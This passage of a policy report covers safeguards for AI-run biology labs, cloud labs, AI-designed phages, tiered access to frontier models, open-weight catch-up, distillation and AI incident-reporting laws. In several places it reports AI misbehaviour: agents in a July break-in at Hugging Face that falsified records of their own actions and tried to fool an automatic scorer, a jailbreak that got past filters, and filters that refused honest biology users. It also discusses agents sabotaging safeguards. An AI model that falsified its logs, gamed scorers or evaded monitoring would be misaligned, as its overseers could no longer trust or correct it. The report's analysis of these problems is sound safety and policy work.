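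In one demonstration, AutoDNA tested a DNA sample for a mutation linked to cancer, and its result matched an earlier clinical test, according to InternetUA's *China creates a laboratory run by artificial intelligence* (2026). In another, it stored a short English sentence in DNA and read it back correctly in 11,382 equipment operations.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared chemicals, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. The *Nature* paper does not show that beginners could do dangerous work with AutoDNA, and it does not measure how much the system would help them.

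AutoDNA therefore moves the need for skill from the person who asks for an experiment to the people who run the laboratory. Someone with no laboratory experience might be able to use it, but could not build, stock or repair it. The need for skilled staff still protects the public as long as those staff control who uses the laboratory and know what it is making, but protects much less if they simply load trays for customers they never meet.

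The restriction to DNA may not last. Chan and colleagues describe another system, BioMARS, in which AI models directed a two-armed robot to grow living cells, and it did so about as well as people working by hand. Many of the beginners in the Active Site trial failed to grow cells.

The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks worries that people supervise AutoDNA too little. He told *Nature*, in a remark Turner quotes, that whoever starts the work is then "not in the loop" and cannot keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, in which people explicitly authorise work and can watch and pause experiments. This concedes most of the criticism, because Chen describes protections the laboratory would need without claiming that it already has them.

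### Renting a laboratory from a distance

Few people could build anything like AutoDNA, but more might be able to rent something similar. Cloud laboratories, such as Ginkgo's, are automated laboratories that customers operate remotely. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) warns that capable models and remote laboratories together make it easier for non-experts to run sophisticated experiments. A customer can design an experiment on a laptop in one country for robots to carry out in another. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that this also complicates export controls. A government can stop a company from shipping a machine abroad, but a customer abroad can still use it remotely.

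*No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this danger is small for now. Only a handful of companies run cloud laboratories, and one reportedly charges at least $250,000 a year. Each has its own specialised software, so a new customer has to set up an experiment with the provider's staff, who ask what it is for. The post also argues that cloud laboratories suit experiments that repeat the same steps thousands of times, like the one at Ginkgo, and are not worth the trouble for small, unusual projects.

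This is a good argument about the present, but most of these obstacles are also inconveniences that the companies want to remove. Agents like AutoDNA's, which translate ordinary language into instructions for machines, could spare customers from having to learn special software. If customers then had no reason to talk to the staff, the provider would lose its best chance to ask questions. As a laboratory becomes easier to use, it therefore needs more formal checks to replace the informal ones.

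### Language models and biological design models

GPT-5 and the agents in AutoDNA are general language models or depend on them. These models learn mostly from text and can explain a method, plan a project or operate software. Biological design models learn from natural DNA or protein sequences and produce new ones. Someone who asks a language model for a dangerous design has to describe it in words, so the model may recognise the request and refuse. Chan and colleagues explain that a biological model cannot detect what its user intends or refuse a request, so its safeguards have to come from outside the model.

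Biological models have usually needed an expert to run them, but language models might reduce the expertise required. In tests at the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that seven language-model agents could begin to operate these biological tools (*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*). The researchers recommend further tests of whether agents can also design things with biological models.

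In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing medicines. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model, because the same abilities could help people do dangerous research.

### The virus that AI designed

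On 6 August 2026, a team led by scientists at Stanford announced in *Science* that it had used AI to design viruses that do not exist in nature. The viruses are bacteriophages, or phages, which infect only bacteria. The scientists hope to use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

Researchers started from a natural phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Two biological models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, wrote thousands of possible genomes. Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) reports that the researchers chose nearly 300 to make and test, and got 16 successful phages. A mixture of the 16 overcame *E. coli* that had become resistant to the original phage. AI wrote the genomes, but people chose the goal, narrowed down the candidates and ran the laboratory work.

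As a precaution, the researchers left viruses that infect people, other animals or plants out of the models' training data. Xinhua's *American scientists use AI to design new viruses* (2026) reports that they also chose a starting phage that scientists had studied for almost a century and that infects only *E. coli*. Juli Peretó, a biochemist at the University of Valencia, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch* that the team's precautions went beyond what the law required.

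The result shows that AI can write the complete genome of a simple virus that works, but not that it can design a virus that infects people. Chan and colleagues found no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in a laboratory that it worked. Oliver Crook of Oxford University, quoted by Xinhua, says the new phages remain similar to natural ones. He says scientists need more experiments to find out whether the models would succeed as often with other kinds of virus.

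Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, finds it reassuring that people had to test the designs one by one and that few of them worked. About 5% of the genomes that reached the laboratory produced a working phage. But a low success rate matters less when testing is cheap, and automated laboratories are meant to make it cheap. García Ojalvo's argument will hold longest where the tests are hard to automate.

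Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published a commentary alongside the study. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reports that they praised the decision to leave out human viruses but warned that it offers only partial protection and that others may be less careful. They think nobody should use these methods to write genomes for viruses that infect people, animals or plants. They write that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not," according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*.

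Brian Hie, who leads the Stanford laboratory, replies that natural pathogens are a greater danger than AI designs because they are easier to get and produce, and that tools like Evo 2 could help defend against them. Hie is describing today's models, while Inglesby and Hanke worry mainly about what people will do with later ones, so both may be right.

### Accidents and deliberate harm

Biosafety means preventing laboratory accidents, such as a leak that infects a technician, while biosecurity means preventing deliberate harm. A laboratory can be very good at one and bad at the other.

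Suppose an automated paint laboratory receives a request to match the yellow in a painting from 1890. Its robots measure the colour, mix the pigments, keep the fumes away from staff and clean up afterwards. The laboratory passes every safety check, but the customer uses the paint to forge the picture. More careful robots would only have improved the forgery. Someone needed to ask who the customer was and why he needed an exact match.

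As a safety check, AutoDNA runs its agents' instrument code in a simulation first, which might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the machine. At Ginkgo, software checked that the equipment could carry out GPT-5's designs. Neither check would detect that a well-planned experiment had a harmful purpose. Turner quotes James Zou making this point in a commentary on AutoDNA: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that a system can do harm without moving a robot, by giving someone dangerous instructions to use elsewhere.

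The same distinction affects how much people need to supervise. A scientist quoted in GEN, a biotechnology magazine, points to the good safety record of self-driving cars and would have people only choose the destination. "We do not need humans to always execute the driving," he says. That is reasonable for accidents, and robots may well make fewer mistakes than tired students. But a self-driving car will also take a burglar to the house he wants to rob, so somebody still has to check what the laboratory is being asked to do.

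### Controls at the laboratory

The laboratory is a good place for that check. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make ideas almost free to generate, while physical tests stay slow and expensive. Making a design real requires equipment and materials, and there are far fewer laboratories to watch than computers.

Chan and colleagues recommend that a person authorise any action with serious safety consequences. At 30 seconds each, approving all 11,382 operations in AutoDNA's storage test would take about 95 hours, and after the first hour the person would probably be clicking without reading. Approving whole classes of work makes more sense. A laboratory might let agents run routine DNA tests without approval, ask for a scientist's approval before any work with living cells, and send anything involving a human pathogen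 to a specialist committee.

The agent would also need new approval to go beyond the class of work it started with, since many small changes can turn a harmless project into a different one. Ginkgo's project had a similar restriction. GPT-5 could suggest any ingredient but could use only those that staff had bought and added to its list.

**Customer checks.** A cloud laboratory provider can check who its customers are, where they work and why they want an experiment. This costs little while providers have few customers, each paying a lot. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* cites a proposal for providers to form a security consortium, modelled on the one DNA makers already have, so that a customer rejected by one provider cannot simply go to another. CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, found that most cloud laboratories screened orders for malicious activity but some did not.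 Customer checks cannot stop someone who owns a laboratory from misusing it, and they do little to stop a trusted employee from doing so.

**Logs.** A complete record of who asked for an experiment, who approved it and what the machines did would help investigators, and might deter employees who could otherwise hide what they were doing. Automated laboratories already record most of what they do, so keeping a complete record adds little cost. *Safe-SDL* (2026) notes that biological laboratories often have to keep such records anyway. But some of the agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face altered records of their own actions, so a laboratory should keep its logs where its agents cannot change them. Logs also prevent little unless somebody reads them in time to stop the work.

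**Independent review of requests.** Someone other than the customer and the agent can examine a proposed experiment before it starts, preferably someone who does not earn money from the order. Software can do the first round of review. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that screens a structured plan of the proposed work and issues a "passport" if the plan passes. The program does not check whether the plan matches the customer's request, or what the laboratory does after the program issues the passport. In the paint example, a form that said "restoration work" would pass, even though the customer had asked for a forgery.

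Reviews also delay honest scientists. If a laboratory receives 10,000 requests a year, all harmless except one, and its software wrongly flags 2% of them, experts have to examine about 200 harmless requests. At half an hour each, that takes 100 hours a year. A company that charges customers $250,000 can easily pay for that time, but a small university laboratory might struggle to. A scientist who needs results during an outbreak also cannot wait weeks for a committee. Laboratories could reduce this work and the delays by approving common kinds of research in advance and keeping experts on call for emergencies.

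These burdens look reasonable for work that could start an epidemic, but excessive for storing a sentence in DNA. If the same rules applied to every automated experiment, reviewers would spend most of their time on work that could never hurt anyone.

### Evidence that is still missing

None of these studies measured how much an automated laboratory helps a beginner. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of beginners the same AI model and the same harmless task, with one group doing the work by hand and the other sending it to robots. They should record every time staff repair a machine, correct a plan or explain a result. Otherwise they might credit the robots with success that came from the staff's help.

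Tests of the safeguards should cover the whole laboratory. Turner wants evaluations to measure what users can do with it and whether its screening catches prohibited experiments before they run. Testers can test the screening safely by declaring something harmless forbidden, such as any protein that glows green, and hiding requests for it among ordinary ones. They could then count how many forbidden requests got through and how many ordinary ones the laboratory wrongly stopped. *BioFirewall* reports tests of its screening software, but nobody tried to break into a working installation.

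Cloud laboratories could also publish how many customers and experiments they turn away each year. A low number could mean that few people try to misuse the laboratories or that the checks miss most of those who do. Results from tests with hidden requests would help show which is true.

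## Whether access can be limited to trusted users

A cloud laboratory with few customers can call each of them to ask what an experiment is for. An AI company may have millions of customers, so it has to use software to screen most requests. Developers block dangerous requests by default and lift some of the blocks for users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

### What happens to a dangerous request

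The safeguards on ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, are an early example. Teran reports in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* that OpenAI expected anyone making a biological weapon to need the system's help for weeks or months. The company would therefore have time to notice a pattern, and did not have to catch every dangerous question immediately.

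Developers check ordinary accounts only lightly. For example, anyone with a paid plan can use Claude Fable 5.2, except in regions where Anthropic bans it.

A model may refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to do this and to avoid giving step-by-step instructions for risky biological work. But a model usually can't verify a user's stated reason for asking, and the group that used Claude Code for spying in 2025 lied about its work.

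Automated filters add a check that does not depend on the model's own judgement. OpenAI sorted biological content into three colour-coded categories. Red covered weapons requests with no legitimate purpose, which the system blocked immediately. Yellow covered information with both scientific and harmful uses, which the system usually discussed only in general terms. Green covered basic science.

Software and human experts also watched for people who broke the rules. OpenAI could suspend their accounts and, in extreme cases, contact the police.

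Anthropic's filters are small AI models called classifiers. When one of them detects a restricted request, Fable passes it to a weaker model to answer rather than refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most of its applications, flagged questions about cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8 and those about biology to Opus 5.

Jailbreaks are tricks for getting past filters. One led to the US export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new filter blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

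Blocking 99% of attempts is not enough if a person can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, regardless of earlier attempts, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the company suspends the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, as long as the person can't easily open another account.

Reviewers also need records. Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable for 30 days by default, which worries businesses with confidential data. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a new system that would store the records in the customer's own cloud. Software would still search them for misuse, but the customer would normally do any human review. This should work against a rogue employee, because the employer would want to catch them, but it would work badly if the whole company were involved in the misuse.

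### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer restrictions in those two fields, and users must apply to use it.

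The safeguards make little difference to most other work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

For security work, Anthropic has three levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | Main checks | What it permits | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations that do security work | Identity, a description of the work, and secure login practices | Investigating attacks, analysing malware and confirming flaws | Two days |
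| Red Team Access | Organisations that test defences by attacking them, with up to 75 users | Evidence of the team's skill and experience, with background checks and stricter security | Authorised test attacks, and building tools for them | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users | A detailed review with the US government, and proof of authority to test such systems | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure | None |

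Anthropic may require an individual to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. It asks organisations for their registration details and relies on them to confirm that they follow its security rules. At every level of access, it forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

A security company also needs separate approval before it uses these abilities for clients. Those clients may not instruct the model or see the model's raw answers. Without these rules, one approved company could pass its access to hundreds of clients whom Anthropic had never checked.

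Biologists apply for access through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The programme adjusts the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves other safeguards in place. In September it had only its first participants, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic had expanded the programme by November.

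Anthropic also has to restrict models below its best one. In a test of designing proteins that attach to chosen targets, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, scored 82.6% with its safeguards switched off. If Anthropic had restricted only Mythos, people could have got nearly the same ability from Opus.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI began by offering its security tools to more people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was adding levels to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme just as Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a small group. Users who passed the strictest checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work.

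OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5. Ordinary users got the standard safeguards, while verified defenders got more precise ones that let them analyse malware or check that a repair worked. The most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialised, authorised work and required stronger verification and more control over accounts. Organisations could confirm that they used login methods resistant to phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving away a password.

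In August, OpenAI introduced two new access tiers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Daybreak Blue provides general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for authorised defensive work such as finding flaws and investigating attacks. Daybreak Red is for more advanced defence and for offensive work. Anthropic divides access in much the same way, between Defense and Red Team Access.

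OpenAI's 2025 plans for ChatGPT agent included a trusted access programme for biology researchers. Teran asked how OpenAI would vet them and balance their needs against security. Those questions are harder than their equivalents in cybersecurity, where a company can give a tester written permission to attack its own network. Nobody owns a disease, so nobody can give similar permission in biology. Biology programmes have to rely more on the applicant's employer and the purpose of the research.

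Opening a programme to more people helps more defenders, but it also raises the chance that one user is dishonest or careless with a password. Dividing access into levels reduces this problem. For example, a hospital investigating a network break-in needs a quick answer, but not a model that will write new attack tools.

### Restricting biological models and data

Vetted access requires someone to run the model and be able to refuse users. Many biological design models can't be restricted this way because academics publish the model files so that other scientists can check and improve them. According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers from six universities, including Johns Hopkins, Oxford and Stanford, warned in 2026 that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments.

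Developers could offer the riskiest biological models only as a service, to users they have checked. Another option is to control the data used to train them. Experts worry most about data that links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or how well it evades the immune system. A database could restrict these records to approved scientists and leave nearly everything else public.

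Supporters of open science object that researchers need one another's data and models to check results and respond to outbreaks. A committee that took a month to approve each request could have delayed the design of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, for example. Restrictions might also favour rich universities, which have staff to handle applications.

Supporters of restricting access reply that the limits can be narrow. Scientists would still publish the genome of a new virus in an outbreak, but they would hold back detailed measurements of which genetic changes make a virus more dangerous. Medical researchers already apply for access to many patients' genetic records, and genetics has continued to advance. Database operators could also approve public health laboratories in advance, so that the laboratories would not have to apply during an emergency.

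Restrictions on data work best before anyone publishes the data, because scientists have much less control over results that thousands of people have already downloaded. The Stanford team left human viruses out of Evo's training data, for example, but this protects people only while others can't add similar data to a published model. Scientists can still decide what to do with the results of their next experiments.

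### Honest users get refused

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Otherwise, it would have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the filters, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The decision benefited people who wanted help with programming, but patients trying to understand a test result got a weaker model.

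Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that at least one safeguard triggered in under 5% of sessions. Because dangerous users are rare, nearly all of those sessions probably belonged to people who meant no harm.

The filters have improved. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for its biology filter and retrained it, which reduced switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. In September it also let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, but not write attacks that exploit them. Users of its programming tool could then expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the security filters.

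These improvements mostly help patients, students and programmers. In August, Fable still sent questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Scientists in those fields can use the company's best model in their work only through vetted access.

Some honest people will have trouble qualifying. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing company without an official accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. Meeting these requirements is reasonable evidence that a business is real, but they exclude talented newcomers.

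Hidden restrictions are worse for users than visible ones. Anthropic at first didn't tell Fable 5 users when it limited some of their requests about developing advanced AI. It estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it made the limits visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A researcher who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened may blame his own idea when the work fails, and he can't report the filter's mistake. Visible limits give attackers some information about what the filter detects, but they also let honest users report its mistakes.

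### The same request can help or harm

A filter has to infer a user's purpose from the request. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Someone making a live vaccine likewise has to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. An honest scientist and someone who intends harm might ask the same question about the venom or the germ.

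Developers look at who is asking as well as what they ask. In its report on the five biological cases, Anthropic concluded that it needed information about accounts and institutions to establish whether a user was legitimate. But a respectable employer is only weak evidence of good intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before any trial. Someone with his job would probably pass any check that an AI company made.

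Checking users at the start therefore can't replace monitoring what they do once approved. Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it keep their data, though some organisations with existing exemptions don't have to. A monitor can compare a scientist's requests with the project she described. If she said she was studying a plant disease and begins asking about human viruses, the company can ask her why. The company will learn much less from this comparison if the project she described really does need dangerous information.

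### States can pass as ordinary customers

Vetting is weakest against governments. Anthropic wrote that the state-linked researchers in its biological cases "routinely evade our access controls", as Bettelheim and Owens report. A passport check can stop a criminal with a crude forgery, but a government can issue a real passport and set up a real company. It can also recruit an approved user or steal a login.

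Anthropic's rules make a stolen login less useful. The codes that let software use the model must expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief can use them, though an agent can do a great deal in that time. The two higher levels also limit the number of users, and from 15 December 2026 even the basic level requires login methods that resist phishing.

David Stiefel of NTI finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the cases in its report. These cases are good evidence that monitoring can work, but they can't show how often it fails, because a company doesn't know about the people it missed.

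Customer checks are unlikely to keep a determined spy agency out for good. Access controls are still worth having against governments, because a state that has to set up false companies and risk exposure may get less help and get it later.

### Open-weight models catch up

Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model privately, so no one can restrict it to trusted users. Access controls on the best closed models therefore protect people only until an open-weight model has the same abilities.

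The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

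The two estimates measure different things, so they do not conflict. Raschka used scores from a broad range of tests, and a model can catch up in general ability before it catches up in hacking. If the gap Epoch AI estimated holds, an open-weight model will match the hacking ability of Mythos 5.2 between early May and early June 2027.

Suppose a company restricts a new hacking ability to trusted users in January, and an open-weight model has it in July. Defenders have six months to repair the flaws that the ability would expose. If there are 1,000 serious flaws and defenders repair 100 a month, 400 are left for attackers in July. If they repair only 20 a month, 880 are left. Even three months at the faster rate would repair 300 flaws, more than the 120 repaired in six months at the slower rate. A company that wants its restrictions to matter should therefore spend money on repairs as well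 as on vetting users.

Repairs to the open-source flaws that Anthropic found have been slow. Even so, limiting access to each new model at first gives defenders another few months and protects people whom criminals would have attacked in that time.

A short delay before wider access may be worth less in biology than in cybersecurity, unless governments have already planned how to use the time. Biology has no list of flaws to repair. Six months is long enough to improve the checks on orders for custom DNA, but rarely long enough to develop a vaccine.

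### Would stopping distillation widen the gap?

American officials blame much of the catching up on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

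Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Anthropic considers such copying a safety risk because a competitor can release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

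Better account checks could lengthen the lead considerably if the official is right, but if the developers' side is right, Chinese companies would still catch up through their own research, only somewhat later. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to block one well-known method of copying Claude's reasoning. If such measures worked and distillation mattered most, the gap should widen over the following months. A wider gap would be weak evidence of this if it appeared just after American companies released much stronger models or Chinese companies lost access to chips.

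Vetted access may make distillation less dangerous. Distillers with ordinary Fable accounts get a weaker model's answers to flagged questions about hacking or viruses, so they can't directly copy Fable's best answers. But they can still copy Fable's general programming skill, and Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to that kind of skill.

### Figures that would show whether vetting works

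Companies could publish how many people apply for each level of access, how many they accept, and how many they later remove. These numbers would be hard to interpret on their own, because a company that removes nobody may have chosen its users well or may not be monitoring them.

Outside testers could apply under invented identities. The company's senior managers would know about the test, but the staff who handle applications would not. Some of the invented applicants should be plausible frauds and others honest newcomers with unusual careers, so that testers can measure the share of frauds admitted and the share of newcomers turned away. Testers could also have a few approved users follow a harmless pattern that the company had agreed to treat as suspicious, and measure how long the company took to notice.

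Experts could estimate how many honest people the filters stop by examining a random sample of blocked requests without knowing who sent them. They should also examine some allowed requests to check for harmful ones, since a company can reduce wrongful refusals by blocking less. The results should list biologists and security workers separately, because an average over all users would hide how often the filters wrongly block these groups.

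The value of the delay is easier to measure. When a company restricts an ability, a body such as AISI could record that date and the date an open-weight model first passes the same test. Software maintainers could report how many of the known flaws they had repaired by then. If open-weight models usually passed the test before maintainers had repaired most of the flaws, stricter vetting would help less than paying more people to write and install repairs.

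## Rules that governments have proposed and adopted

Customer checks do not cover the models that an AI company uses itself, such as the research model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Only the company's own rules and the law can restrict an automated researcher used inside the company.

By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force for the largest AI developers, and New York's was due to take effect in January. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, and its government testers depended on companies' cooperation. Many of the stronger measures, including mandatory safety testing and limits on self-improving AI, were still proposals.

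### Thresholds for automated AI research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds for AI used inside companies. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its contributors include researchers at Chinese and Western universities and laboratories.

A developer reaches the first threshold when agents automate most of its internal research and engineering, so that losing them would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, the developer should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe, even if agents do most of that work. It should also be able to detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power, for example to train a model without permission. Agents should not be able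 to sabotage either safeguard, unless there is strong evidence that they are trustworthy.

OpenAI may be close to this threshold. In a survey, its median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents, which is not far below half. The survey did not measure what the company would actually lose.

The second threshold concerns agents that can, within about a year, improve AI to the point where it could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would need only a handful of people with general technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Before agents reach this threshold, developers should promptly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally. They should also protect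 their software from well-funded attackers, dishonest employees and the AI itself.

Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross the second threshold. They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so reaching one would not oblige a company to stop. They also warn that a company that waits for a threshold will be too late, because most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

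Governments would need to know how close companies are to building AI that improves itself. OpenAI proposes a law requiring it and its competitors to track their progress towards this publicly. This would help most if every company used the same measures, since a figure such as agent-workdays can rise without any useful work getting done.

Pachocki wants to turn companies' voluntary commitments into safety standards they must meet to continue development. He suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Auditors can find a problem, but they need government backing to make a company fix it. A national agency can stop a domestic company but not its foreign rivals. An international body could apply the same rule to all of them, if their governments agreed.

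A rule that limits work on one model may redirect research to other models without slowing it much. According to OpenAI's figures, the computing power it gave to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in a week after it restricted work on Astra in August. Work on other models made up for about 85% of the fall.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, including how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, according to Cal OES's official reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

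A summary's usefulness depends on the quality of the assessment behind it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that companies have a reason to skip assessments or do them badly if the law requires reports on them but sets no minimum standard.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if it creates an imminent risk of death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to another law firm, O'Melveny.

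None of this made OpenAI report the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the attack may have met parts of this definition, but that the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy.

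They and Snow gave their views before the outside review of the attack was published. The review found that some agents had falsified records of their actions, which makes it easier to argue that the attack involved deception, although those agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. People still disagree about whether the attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the review, clearly thinks it did.

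The definition also requires companies to reach conclusions too early. A company may need a long investigation to establish whether a model deceived it, and the state wants reports partly to learn such things. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological ability, and security failures, even if nobody was harmed.

SB 53 might still apply to the July attack, because a large developer can face penalties for failing to follow its own published framework. Some promises that began as voluntary are therefore enforceable. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack.

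Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's sandboxes shared a service with internet access, but an annual audit could also have missed it.

### New York and the European Union

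New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53, but Arnold and Llerena point out that it and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way SB 53 does. The New York law was not in force in July, and it probably would not have required a report even if it had been.

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Leading developers must adopt a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out how to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

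| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 for these duties, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code interprets as 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
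| Models used only internally | The framework must cover them, and the state gets summaries of risk assessments | Broadly follows California | Unclear for models that the company never offers in the EU |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ enormously. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million under the EU law.

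The European code also fits the July attack better than the American definition, because its list of serious incidents includes serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. But the Act is about models that companies put on the European market, and most of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model. The few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol might have been enough to create a duty to report. Even then, the European Commission could not have fined OpenAI for breaking the rules in July, because its power to issue fines began on 2 August. If research models are outside the Act, a company could run an automated researcher internally for years without falling under these duties.

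### What California may require next

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other requires a state register of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law requires every leading developer to submit its models to independent safety tests.

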